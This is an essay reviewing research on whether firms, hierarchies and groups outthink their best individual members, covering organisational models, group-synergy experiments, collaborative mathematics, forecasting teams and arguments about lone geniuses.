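In *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, Schulte and Grüner (2003) allowed the managers to make mistakes. They found that Radner's design chose better as well as faster than two more regular hierarchies. If each manager picks the better of two proposals nine times in ten, the paper's formula gives a lone manager less than a 1% chance of choosing the best of the 1,024. Thirty-two managers have a 16% chance, and 512 have a 35% chance. The lone manager does badly because a proposal near the start of the pile has to win about a thousand comparisons, compared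 with only ten when there are 512 managers.

Most of that improvement comes from the order of the comparisons. One person with a notebook could run the same knockout tournament with the same 35% chance, but would take far longer. The figures assume that mistakes are independent. If all the managers undervalue the same unusual proposal, the hierarchy will probably reject it, however many managers it has.

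### What summaries leave out

Radner's method works for tasks that can be split up and recombined in any order, such as adding up sales or finding the largest number. A manager can pass on a subtotal without losing anything needed for the final total. Many business reports can't be condensed without losing something that may matter. If every manager condenses ten one-page reports into one page, a thousand pages become a single page after three rounds, and in each round managers have to decide what to drop before anyone knows what will matter.

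Facts that matter only in combination are the most likely to be lost when reports are summarised. Suppose one factory reports that a new glue softens in the heat, and a warehouse reports that it has moved some stock next to a boiler. Each manager reasonably leaves the detail out of the summary, so nobody sees the two facts together. A person who had read both reports might have noticed the problem at once.

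Important warnings can also fail to reach the top. The commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger found that the officials who approved the launch didn't know the contractor had at first advised against launching in such cold weather. More capacity at the top wouldn't have helped unless someone had passed the warning on.

Summarising also takes time, so the information is older when it reaches the top. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied a firm that sets its production by forecasting the total demand from all its sales offices. Having more offices helps the forecast because unrelated ups and downs partly cancel, and figures from one office may help predict demand at another. But combining more reports takes longer, so the forecast may leave out the latest figures.

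Van Zandt and Radner explain why a large firm can't always do as well as ten small ones by copying them. Ten divisions could each forecast as quickly as a small firm, but someone would still have to combine their forecasts. If the divisions skipped that step and acted separately, they would in effect be ten small firms.

The delay doesn't always outweigh the benefits. A large firm can combine this morning's figures from a few offices with last week's from the rest, and Van Zandt and Radner found conditions under which costs kept falling as the firm grew. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* presents a related model in which lower offices make some of the decisions, which allows larger hierarchies. These hierarchies still have a maximum size, because in a large enough one the head office's work is worth less than it costs. The best size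 is smaller when the surroundings change faster.

### Sending hard problems to rarer experts

The economist Luis Garicano described a different use for hierarchy in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, people can't tell from a problem who knows how to solve it, so they solve the problems they can and pass the others up to someone who knows more. Learning is expensive, so most workers learn to solve only common problems, and a few experts learn to solve rare ones.

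Suppose a firm has a thousand technicians who each meet one problem a day, and each can solve 90% of problems. They pass the other 100 to managers. If listening to a problem and answering it takes a tenth of a day, ten managers can deal with all 100 in a day. The managers solve 90 and pass the last ten to one expert, who has just enough time for them. If the expert solves nine, the firm has solved 999 of its thousand problems with 1,011 people, and only one of them needed to learn about the rarest cases.

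The time it takes to ask for help largely determines how a firm is structured. If a question took a fifth of a day instead of a tenth, the firm would need twice as many managers and two experts, and it might do better to train the technicians instead. When communication gets easier, firms can rely more on experts, and ordinary workers need to know less. Workers can solve more problems themselves when learning gets easier.

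Garicano and Hubbard's *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* compares a related model with 1992 data on thousands of American law offices. The model starts from the fact that knowledge takes the same effort to acquire however often someone uses it. A tax lawyer whose colleagues bring her every difficult tax case therefore gets more use out of her training than one who also handles divorces.

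Real groups don't always find this arrangement. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) tested the model in a laboratory, where group members chose what to learn and how to use it. When a task needed rare knowledge, the best plan was for one member to learn it and be available to help the others. Most groups eventually chose an efficient division of labour, but some settled on an inefficient one.

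Garicano's hierarchy lets a firm apply an expert's knowledge to many more problems, which is one reason a hospital can treat so many kinds of illness. But only one person works on each problem at a time, and nobody in the firm solves anything too hard for the expert at the top. The model also describes how problems reach people who already know how to solve them, whereas a research laboratory often faces problems that nobody can solve yet. Passing those upwards may only take up the director's time.

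### Jobs that have to wait their turn

Even perfect communication wouldn't let a company divide every job. Amdahl's law gives the limit. It's named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a calculation that must run in sequence limit what extra processors can achieve. If a fraction s of a job must be done in sequence and n workers share the rest equally, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

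1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

Suppose a job takes one person 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours are work that can't be divided among people. A hundred people can split the other 900 hours and finish the job in 109 hours, about nine times faster. A thousand people need just under 101 hours. No number of people can finish in less than 100 hours, so the job can never go more than ten times faster.

Including the time workers spend talking to each other produces something like Brooks's law. If each worker on this job had to spend half an hour with every other worker, the quickest team would have about 42 people and would take 142 hours. A hundred people would take 159 hours, and two hundred would take 204.

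A company can often avoid Amdahl's limit by taking on more work. A team of a thousand can't write one report much faster than a team of a hundred, but it can write ten reports at once. This is Miles's main reason for thinking that companies can have superhuman throughput but not superhuman latency. He compares adding up a long list of numbers, which people can easily share, with working through a simulation second by second, where each second must be finished before anyone can start the next.

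Miles also argues that a system can't have lower latency than its slowest component. That is right when one person has to deal with an event from start to finish. A company of a thousand drivers, for example, can't brake faster than one driver. But companies can greatly reduce the latency of work that can be divided. Radner's 512 managers choose a project in 11 units of time instead of 1,024. Even a job that must be done in sequence can continue overnight if another shift takes over. How far a company can reduce latency is limited by the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

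Most companies are much slower than that limit. If five managers must each spend ten minutes approving a purchase, and the form waits a day on each desk, fifty minutes of work takes five days. Hiring a sixth manager helps if it shortens the queues, but not if the new manager also has to sign the form.

### Profit per employee

The best-known evidence that size makes companies less productive comes from the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West. Lehrer (2010) reported in *A Physicist Solves the City* that they studied more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees grows, whereas they had found that productivity rises with size in cities. West blamed bureaucracy, saying that a company starts with a new idea but hires people "to keep track of the paper clips" once it succeeds.

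ScaleUpNation, a consultancy for growing companies, gives a breakdown from West's book *Scale*, which uses data on 28,853 American companies from 1950 to 2009. When one company has ten times as many employees as another, its results are typically larger by these multiples:

| Measure | Multiple for ten times the staff |
|---|---|
| Direct costs of what it sells | 10 |
| Sales | 9.5 |
| Overheads, including depreciation, interest and tax | 8.8 |
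| Sales minus direct costs | 8.3 |
| Profit after all costs | 6.2 |

Sales per employee are only 5% lower in the larger company, but profit per employee is 38% lower. Profit exaggerates the difference because it is the small gap between two large numbers, sales and costs. If a small firm has sales of $100 million and costs of $92 million, it keeps $8 million. A firm with ten times the staff might have sales of $950 million and costs of $900 million, which leaves $50 million, only about six times the profit.

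The breakdown also counts against West's explanation. Overheads grow more slowly than staff, whereas swollen bureaucracy should make them grow faster, although the figure includes interest and tax as well as administration. ScaleUpNation suggests that price competition keeps forcing a company's sales back towards its costs. If so, customers get much of the benefit of a large company's work, and its profits are a poor measure of how well it thinks. Wei's *Cities are superlinear, companies are not* quotes a conversation in which West called his interpretation "still speculative".

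The results also depend on how one measures size. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Company scaling and its deviations*, compared American companies by their sales. They found that companies with ten times the sales had only 4.7 times the staff, so sales per employee roughly doubled, which is the opposite of what West's figures suggest.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Companies with similar sales have very different numbers of employees, and when data are this scattered, the usual way of fitting a line makes growth look less than proportional whether it estimates staff from sales or sales from staff. Based on the figures Xu and colleagues give, estimating sales from staff would link ten times the staff with only about 3.3 times the sales. The companies with the most staff include many that need a lot of people relative to their sales, such as supermarkets, while those with the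 highest sales include many that need few, such as oil traders. So a less-than-proportional result doesn't by itself show that a company becomes less productive as it grows.

Loss-making companies also can't appear on this kind of graph, because a negative number has no logarithm. Small listed companies tend to lose money more often, so leaving out the losses makes small companies look more profitable than they are. The apparent fall in profit per employee is therefore fairly weak evidence about organisation. Even if West's figures are exactly right, a company with ten times the staff still makes six times the profit, so it is more powerful, though by less than its size would suggest.

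### Large and small research teams

Research is closer to thinking than profit is. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects to see whether each replaced earlier work or built on it. They count a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it relied on, because it seems to have become a new starting point. If later papers cite it together with that earlier work, they count it as developing existing ideas.

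To calculate a paper's disruption score, researchers take the number of later papers that cite it but not its sources, subtract the number that cite both, and divide the result by the number that cite either. If seven later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and one cites only the sources, the score is (7 − 2)/10, or 0.5. Wu, Wang and Evans found that smaller teams' work was more disruptive on average, while larger teams more often developed existing ideas. The pattern remained when they compared work by the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so it is not only because original people prefer to work alone.

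The score is a rough measure, though. A longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score even if its ideas are just as new. Large teams also attempt different projects from small ones. About a thousand people signed the paper that announced the first detection of gravitational waves, and no small team could have built and run the detectors. But the example fits the general pattern quite well, because this enormous organisation was testing a prediction that one person, Einstein, had made a century earlier.

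### Growing a whole field

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that keeping up Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had also fallen in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

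Research may have slowed because the easiest discoveries were made first. A single immortal researcher would then have slowed down too, so the slowdown doesn't show that large groups of researchers think badly. To separate the effect of harder discoveries from the effect of group size, growth models often make research output proportional to R^λ, where R is the number of researchers working at once and the exponent λ is between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, many researchers working at once produce less than the same amount of labour done in sequence, which is called a parallelisation penalty.

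With λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in staff multiplies output by ten, the square root of 100. If one researcher could do all that work in sequence, output would rise a hundredfold, so working in parallel loses 90% of the potential output. With λ = 0.75, the same increase in staff multiplies output by about 32. The table compares these penalties with Amdahl's law for a job in which one tenth of the work must be done in sequence.

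| People | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 32 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

For a hundred people, λ = 0.5 and Amdahl's law give nearly the same answer, but for ten thousand they differ tenfold. Amdahl's law describes a single job, which eventually can't go any faster. The growth models describe a whole field, where extra researchers can always start another project, even if it's less promising or duplicates someone else's.

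Nobody knows the value of λ precisely. Bloom and colleagues mostly assumed no penalty and used 0.75 as a check, while Tom Davidson, who models the pace of AI progress, chose 0.7 as his best guess in 2023. The number of researchers and the stock of past discoveries have grown together for decades, so it's hard to tell whether progress per researcher fell because of crowding or because the remaining ideas were harder. If λ were 0.5, the eighteenfold increase in chip researchers would have amounted to only about a fourfold increase in effective research, and crowding would explain much of the apparent decline.

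The penalty probably also depends on how a field grows. A field that expands a hundredfold in a year has to hire less able people and train them all at once, while one that grows over fifty years can train each generation properly. Rival companies may unknowingly repeat one another's experiments, but a single laboratory can avoid this by keeping good records. Copying AI workers would avoid the need for weaker recruits, but the copies could still duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same experiment to finish.

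## Experiments that set groups against their best members

A group can easily beat its average member. If four colleagues let the cleverest of them answer every question, they'll beat their average without working anything out together. Beating the best member is a much better test of an emergent ability, because the group has to do something that none of its members could do alone. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) call beating the average member weak synergy and beating the best member strong synergy.

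Researchers usually compare people who work together with the same number of people who work separately, whom psychologists call a nominal group. How researchers pick the best of the separate workers can strongly affect the comparison. If three equally good people each take a test alone, the top score will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above what any of them usually gets, purely by luck. A real group that performed exactly at their usual level would therefore seem to lose to its "best member". A fairer method is to pick the best member beforehand from earlier results, as a manager would have to.

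### Tasks and process losses

The psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in 1972 that the right standard for judging a group depends on its task. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, imagine people who can each pull 100 kg alone, and groups of four that pull 105 kg. The groups beat one person but fall far short of the 400 kg that four people should be able to pull.

Pulling a weight is an additive task, in which everyone's efforts add up. In a disjunctive task the group has to settle on one answer, so it could do as well as its best member. Adding people makes it more likely that somebody finds the right answer, though each new person helps less than the one before. In a conjunctive task everyone has to succeed, so the group is limited by its weakest member. If each climber has a 90% chance of getting past an overhang, everyone in a roped party of four will get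 past it 66% of the time, and everyone in a party of ten only 35% of the time.

Process loss is the gap between what a group's members could achieve if their efforts were perfectly combined and what the group actually achieves. Some of it comes from poor coordination. In a brainstorming session only one person can talk at a time, so groups nearly always produce fewer ideas than the same number of people writing separately. Some also comes from lower effort, since people may try less hard when nobody can tell who is slacking.

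Rank can also cause process loss. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study in which Torrance gave a problem to US Air Force crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to choose the right answer about one time in ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, and one time in three when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it.

A group with only process losses could never beat its best member on a disjunctive task. Later psychologists therefore added process gains to Steiner's account, to cover cases where people do better together than their separate abilities would predict. Strong synergy requires gains larger than the losses.

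### Shaw's puzzles

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave logic puzzles to individuals and to groups of four. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. On the first three puzzles, individuals found 5 correct solutions in 63 attempts, while groups found 8 in 15.

Shaw thought the groups did better because members caught one another's mistakes. Nobody solved the last two problems, but AI Impacts notes that most of the suggestions the groups rejected while working on them were wrong, and that members usually rejected someone else's suggestion rather than their own. Hutchins later saw much the same on navy ships.

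Shaw compared groups with single individuals, but four people have four chances to find the answer. Lorge and Solomon (1955) argued in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* that her results might reflect only the members' separate abilities. If one person has an 8% chance of solving a puzzle, four people working alone have a 28% chance that at least one of them will. Shaw's groups succeeded 53% of the time, but there were only five of them, so luck may explain part of the difference.

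Lorge and Solomon's other model divides a puzzle into stages. Suppose there are two stages and each person has a 40% chance of solving each one. One person then has a 16% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and four people working separately have a 50% chance that at least one of them solves it. If the four share their progress, they need only one person who can solve the first stage and one who can solve the second, so their chance rises to 76%. Such a group will often solve a puzzle that none of its members would have solved alone. Lorge and Solomon offered this as a reason not to attribute the groups' success to interaction, but by today's definition it is strong synergy. The members also have to interact, if only to tell one another what they have found.

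### Breaking a code

Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues at the University of Illinois reported clearer evidence in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). They gave 760 students a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. Some students worked alone and the rest in groups of two to five. On each turn they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed what a letter stood for and learned whether they were right. The aim was to break the code in as few turns as possible.

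Adding two letters at a time is a slow way to work out which digit each letter stands for. The ten digits always add up to 45, so a student who asks for the sum of all ten letters gets a two-letter answer that reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. It may take some insight to think of this, but anyone who hears the idea can see that it works.

Groups of three, four and five used more complex sums than the best of the same number of individuals, and needed fewer turns. Scientific American reported that pairs did about as well as two people working separately. The results for the larger groups are strong evidence that groups can beat their best member, because the researchers compared each group with whichever individual turned out to do best, even if luck helped. But groups of five did no better than groups of three, so the study gives no reason to expect a group of fifty to do better still.

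The result also depends on the problem. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately to find a hidden rule from examples. The groups were as good as the best individual at avoiding implausible rules, but only as good as the second best at finding the correct one. Several rules can fit the same examples, so a member who has found the right one may have no way to prove it to the others. The groups were better at rejecting errors than at recognising the correct rule, which fits what Shaw saw.

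### Assigning students to rooms

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) tested whether groups do better when a problem is more complicated. The researchers asked 1,200 people to solve problems alone, which let them identify the best performers in advance. Of these, 828 people took part in a second round, either alone or in groups of three. They obtained complete results for 234 individuals and 196 groups.

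The participants had up to ten minutes to assign students to dormitory rooms. They scored points for giving students rooms the students liked, but had to obey rules, such as keeping two particular students apart. A simple version might have six students, four rooms and two rules, while a complex one might have 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Group members could send one another messages and move different students at the same time.

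The groups' solutions were better than those of a randomly chosen member but slightly worse than those of the member with the highest earlier score. The groups were slow on simple problems. On the most complex problems, they were as fast as the fastest member and more efficient than every type of best member. The researchers defined efficiency as the score divided by the time taken.

The software recorded every move, so Almaatouq and colleagues could see how groups and individuals spent their time. After finding their best solution, groups spent longer than individuals looking for another one and then deciding to submit. This wasted about the same amount of time on simple and complex problems. But on complex problems the groups reached their best solution sooner than individuals did, which saved more time than they wasted.

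The groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest appointing a leader who can end the discussion, and saving the best solution so that the group can go back to it. The groups tried more solutions over a wider range but didn't find better ones than the best individual did, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

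The efficiency result is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures elapsed time rather than total labour. A group of three that finishes in the same time as one person has used three times as much labour. The experiment shows that a few people can finish a complicated job sooner, which is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't show that they think better together than their best member does alone.

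### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists explain by a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. According to ASCB's *Choosing Group Characteristics*, they tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources.

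*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that one factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. The factor predicted groups' performance on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for checkers against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design problem. Squaring these correlations shows that it explained about 27% of the differences between groups at checkers and 8% at design. The average intelligence of a group's members correlated with the factor at only about 0.15. Groups scored higher on it when members took more equal turns at speaking and were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, though so many people score near the top of that eye test that it may not separate them well.

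In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the results of this and related studies and concluded that a single factor didn't adequately explain how groups' scores varied between tasks. That same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people. *High-performing teams*, a later study of the same question, quotes their finding that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ.

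Woolley and her co-author Thomas Malone helped write the reply, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). It pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How well members collaborated was about twice as important as their individual skill in predicting that factor. The pooled data make it harder to dismiss the factor as an accident of one study. But it's difficult to measure collaboration without partly measuring the group's performance.

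Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, examined how well the factor predicts performance on other tasks. Across 857 groups, the correlation was 0.26, so the factor explained about 7% of the differences between groups. Only four of the studies, covering 366 groups, accounted for members' own intelligence, so most of this evidence can't answer Bates and Gupta's objection.

Even if a general factor exists, it would show only that some groups are consistently better than others, not that groups are cleverer than their best members. A group could come top on every task in the battery and still do worse on each one than its cleverest member would have done alone.

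### Kasparov against the World

Laboratory groups are small and usually consist of strangers who work together for less than an hour. A few public experiments have been much larger. In June 1999 Microsoft invited anyone with an internet connection to join a team playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The team had 24 hours to vote on each move, and normally played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won in October after 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

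A simple vote among 50,000 mostly ordinary players would probably have produced ordinary chess. But four young experts published recommendations before each vote, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, soon became much more influential than the others. Her suggestion for the tenth move led to positions that Kasparov hadn't prepared for. She read the ideas on the team's online forum, checked them with strong players, including a group of Russian grandmasters, and organised the results into a large collection of possible continuations. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth.

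In practice the team used best-of-N selection with a well-informed judge, and the voters contributed mainly by trusting her. This arrangement broke down near the end. The voters rejected her choice for move 51, and somebody claimed to have cast many false votes. Her advice on move 58 reached the public too late, and the team chose a move that lost quickly.

Kasparov wasn't a member of the team, so his victory doesn't show that the team was weaker than its best member. Krush was far below his level and would almost certainly have lost much sooner alone. It is less clear that the team played better than one of its grandmasters would have with a day for every move and a computer, and nobody ran that comparison. The game also wasn't quite fair, because the team discussed its plans on a public forum where Kasparov could read them.

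### Mathematics on the internet

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a hard mathematical problem together. He proposed finding a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns something like noughts and crosses in many dimensions. If you fill a fixed fraction of the cells, however small, you must complete a line once there are enough dimensions. Two mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1991, but they used advanced methods from another field.

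Gowers called the collaboration Polymath. Anyone could post an idea, even a half-finished one, and after 37 days he announced that the group had probably succeeded. By then 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments. But they were an unusually able group that included Gowers and Terence Tao, who had both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. So the project showed that excellent mathematicians can think together quickly in public, but not that many average ones can match an excellent one.

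A later Polymath project makes it easier to separate what the group did from what individuals did. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who worked alone, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers less than 70 million apart. Zhang hadn't tried to make the number as small as possible. His argument had several parts that people could improve separately, and a Polymath group led by Tao reduced the gap to 4,680 within months. James Maynard then found a different method on his own that reduced it to 600. He joined the group, which used his method to reach 246. The group made rapid progress once somebody had found a way in, but each new way in came from one person. (Tao had also found something close to Maynard's method independently.)

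Tao's Equational Theories Project, which he began in September 2024, tackled a problem that was much easier to divide. The goal was to determine, for each pair of laws drawn from 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether a system that obeys the first must also obey the second. For example, an operation that gives the same result when you swap two numbers may still give different results when you group three numbers differently. The average of 1 and 3 is the same in either order, but averaging 1 and 3 and then averaging the result with 5 gives 3.5, while averaging 3 and 5 first and then averaging 1 with the result gives 2.5.

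The project had to answer 22,028,942 questions like this one. A mathematician who spent a minute on each would need 42 years without sleep. Contributors submitted their answers as computer-checked proofs in a language called Lean, so they didn't have to take each other's work on trust. Software answered most of the questions within weeks, and people concentrated on the difficult ones, some of which required new ideas. By April 2025 the project had answered all the questions and checked the proofs. No single member could have produced so much, but it's hard to say whether the group solved any question that was too difficult for its best member.

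### Teams of forecasters

Forecasters can't check their answers with a computer, and may wait months to learn who was right. From 2011 to 2015 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a country leaving the euro. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to work alone and others to online teams, whose members could share articles and question one another's reasoning. In the first year the teams were about 23% more accurate than the people working alone.

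The researchers then put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of about a dozen. Tetlock reported that they became 50% more accurate on average, although people picked for an outstanding year would normally be expected to do slightly worse the next. Their teams also beat prediction markets, in which people bet on events, by 15% to 30%. The teams did well partly because their members were unusually good forecasters, and partly because each team pooled its members' forecasts by taking the median. The random assignment in the first year is the best evidence that talking to one another also helped.

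These comparisons don't show how often a team beat its best member, but that may be the wrong measure for forecasting. About 30% of superforecasters lost that status the following year. If nobody can tell in advance who will be most accurate, a team can be a better choice than any one person, even if one member always turns out to have been more accurate than the team.

### When a group beats its best member

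*The Task Space* reports the broadest test so far. Its 1,231 participants worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 different tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions but the best individual in only 26%. Depending on the task, their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better. The best individual was identified after the results were known, so the comparison probably makes groups look somewhat worse than they would against someone a manager had to choose beforehand.

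Groups were most likely to win when a correct answer was easy to demonstrate. They were good at unscrambling words, because everyone recognises a word once somebody says it, and bad at moral dilemmas. They also beat their best member at making words from a set of letters but not at writing advertisements, though both tasks need creativity. The researchers suggest that groups spent their time arguing about whether an advertisement was appealing, but had no need to argue about whether "table" was a word. They didn't vary how easy the answers were to check within the same task, so some other difference between the tasks might be responsible. But Laughlin's results with codes and hidden rules support the same explanation.

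Groups also did better when they could divide the work, although this mattered much less in the study's predictions. Complexity helps groups only if the task has parts to share. As the tasks became more complex, groups of three compared better with individuals in the room problem but worse in Whac-a-Mole, a game where players hit targets as they pop up. When groups invented categories for sorting food, they produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. That beats the best member, but three people working separately might have produced more.

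Members also have to make different mistakes. In Lorge and Solomon's two-stage puzzle, four people who share their progress have a 76% chance of success, but only if they fail independently. If they all used the same method and always got stuck in the same places, their chance would be 16%, the same as for one person working alone. However well they worked together, nobody could solve a stage that the others couldn't or notice what they had overlooked.

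## The argument that one genius outthinks many linked people

Some problems may amount to a single stage that almost nobody can solve. Sharing progress wouldn't help ordinary people with such a problem, because there would be no progress to share. This is the idea behind a common argument that one genius can outthink any number of linked people. A genius here is someone whose ability in a field far exceeds that of nearly everyone else who works in it. The argument runs roughly like this:

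1. Some problems have many interacting parts, and one mind has to consider them all together.
2. The links between people carry too little information for several minds to do this jointly.
3. Extra people of the same ability add only more of the same kind of thought.
4. So no number of ordinary people can equal a genius on such problems.

Suppose a problem involves eight facts, and an ordinary person can think about four at a time. Two people who split the facts evenly will consider only 12 of the 28 possible pairs. Six people can cover every pair if someone sorts the facts into four groups of two and gives each person a different combination of two groups. But if the answer depends on how all eight facts fit together, nobody who can think about only four at a time will see it, however many people work on the problem.

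Nobody knows how many important problems are like this. People can often make room in their minds by using notes and definitions, but a genius can use them too and might still stay ahead.

### Bigger brains and more brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared the gains from better brains with the gains from more brains. He wanted to know how quickly an AI that redesigned itself might improve, so he looked at what evolution had gained by improving our ancestors' brains.

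Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have been to the Moon, although a human brain is only about four times as large. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans are also far more numerous and communicate much better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of brain size. In an imaginary debate he wrote, one side argues that chimpanzees probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. The other side replies that no single human brain could have discovered electricity and put it to use. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed thresholds in both communication and abstract thought, but he doubted that they had crossed every threshold there is.

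Ordinary people differ in an important way from the chimpanzees that make the genius argument look very plausible. A thousand chimpanzees presumably couldn't do algebra any better than one, and a chimpanzee can't follow algebra even when taught. Physics students, however, learn general relativity every year, so an ordinary physicist can evidently understand the theory even if that physicist could never have discovered it.

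Yudkowsky thought that brain size explained little of the difference in intelligence between people. His usual example of a genius was the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain wasn't noticeably larger than average. If von Neumann's advantage lay mostly in how his brain worked, another thousand ordinary brains would add more brain tissue, which ordinary people already had enough of.

The history of the human brain also suggests that extra thinking inside one head was very useful. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When its methods improved, evolution could have shrunk our ancestors' brains to save energy without reducing their abilities. Instead, their brains grew. Yudkowsky inferred that larger brains were still bringing significant benefits, but he admitted that he had hardly any idea how large those benefits were. This history also doesn't show whether one larger brain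 is more useful than two smaller ones.

As evidence that one genius can outthink many linked people, Yudkowsky cited the chess match between Kasparov and the World. The 5,000 or so people who voted on a typical move together had thousands of times as many connections between their neurons as Kasparov did, but they lost. Yudkowsky argued that a voter who had analysed a position carefully couldn't copy the resulting state of mind into a hundred others so that each could explore a variation. In a later footnote, he conceded that Kasparov's access to the team's forum substantially weakened this evidence.

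Yudkowsky also thought that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade was worth much more than extra people. But he mostly blamed scientific bureaucracy and other human failings, which needn't affect every kind of mind. His argument therefore leaves open whether better-organised or better-connected minds could work together more effectively.

### Medals and deaths

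A few scientists produce far more than the rest. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of people who wrote n papers was about 1/n² of the number who wrote one. For every hundred scientists with one paper, about 25 had two and one had ten. By this rule, 61% of scientists write a single paper and 6% write ten or more.

A few scientists could collect most of the citations even if they are no better than their colleagues. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, the page of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that this will happen if people mostly cite papers that others have already cited. The commenter claimed that this effect explains nearly all of the inequality in citations, but gave no data there.

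Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, avoided much of this difficulty by measuring ability before anyone's career began. They followed 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students attempt six hard problems worth seven points each. After allowing for country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department, though this figure is rather uncertain because only about ten of the competitors won the medal.

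Exceptional ability is worth a lot, but more people can make up for some of it. If each extra point goes with 4.3% more citations, someone who scores 20 points higher would typically have about 2.3 times as many, so two or three lower scorers might match one higher scorer. Fifty graduates of the top departments should on average win as many Fields Medals as one olympiad gold medallist. Someone who accepts the genius argument could reply that the graduates who win are geniuses whom the olympiad missed. If so, a larger group does better because it is more likely to include a genius, and its ordinary members contribute little.

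Even exceptional people seem to depend on their surroundings. Agarwal and Gaule found that International Mathematical Olympiad competitors from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than competitors from rich countries with the same score. They couldn't determine how much of the gap was due to worse universities and how much to people choosing better-paid careers.

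Sudden deaths are another way to measure a star's contribution. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the unexpected deaths of 112 leading academics. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined 63 such deaths in the life sciences. High-quality output fell significantly only among coauthors whose expertise was close to the star's. Si and Wang propose that these coauthors had been picking up know-how that is hard to put into words. This fits the idea that limited communication between people fails to convey much of a star's thinking.

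But a field can do well without its star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compared the specialised fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars had lived, leaving out the stars' own papers. After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% less in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so these outsiders made up for the loss within five years. Their extra papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to be among the most cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

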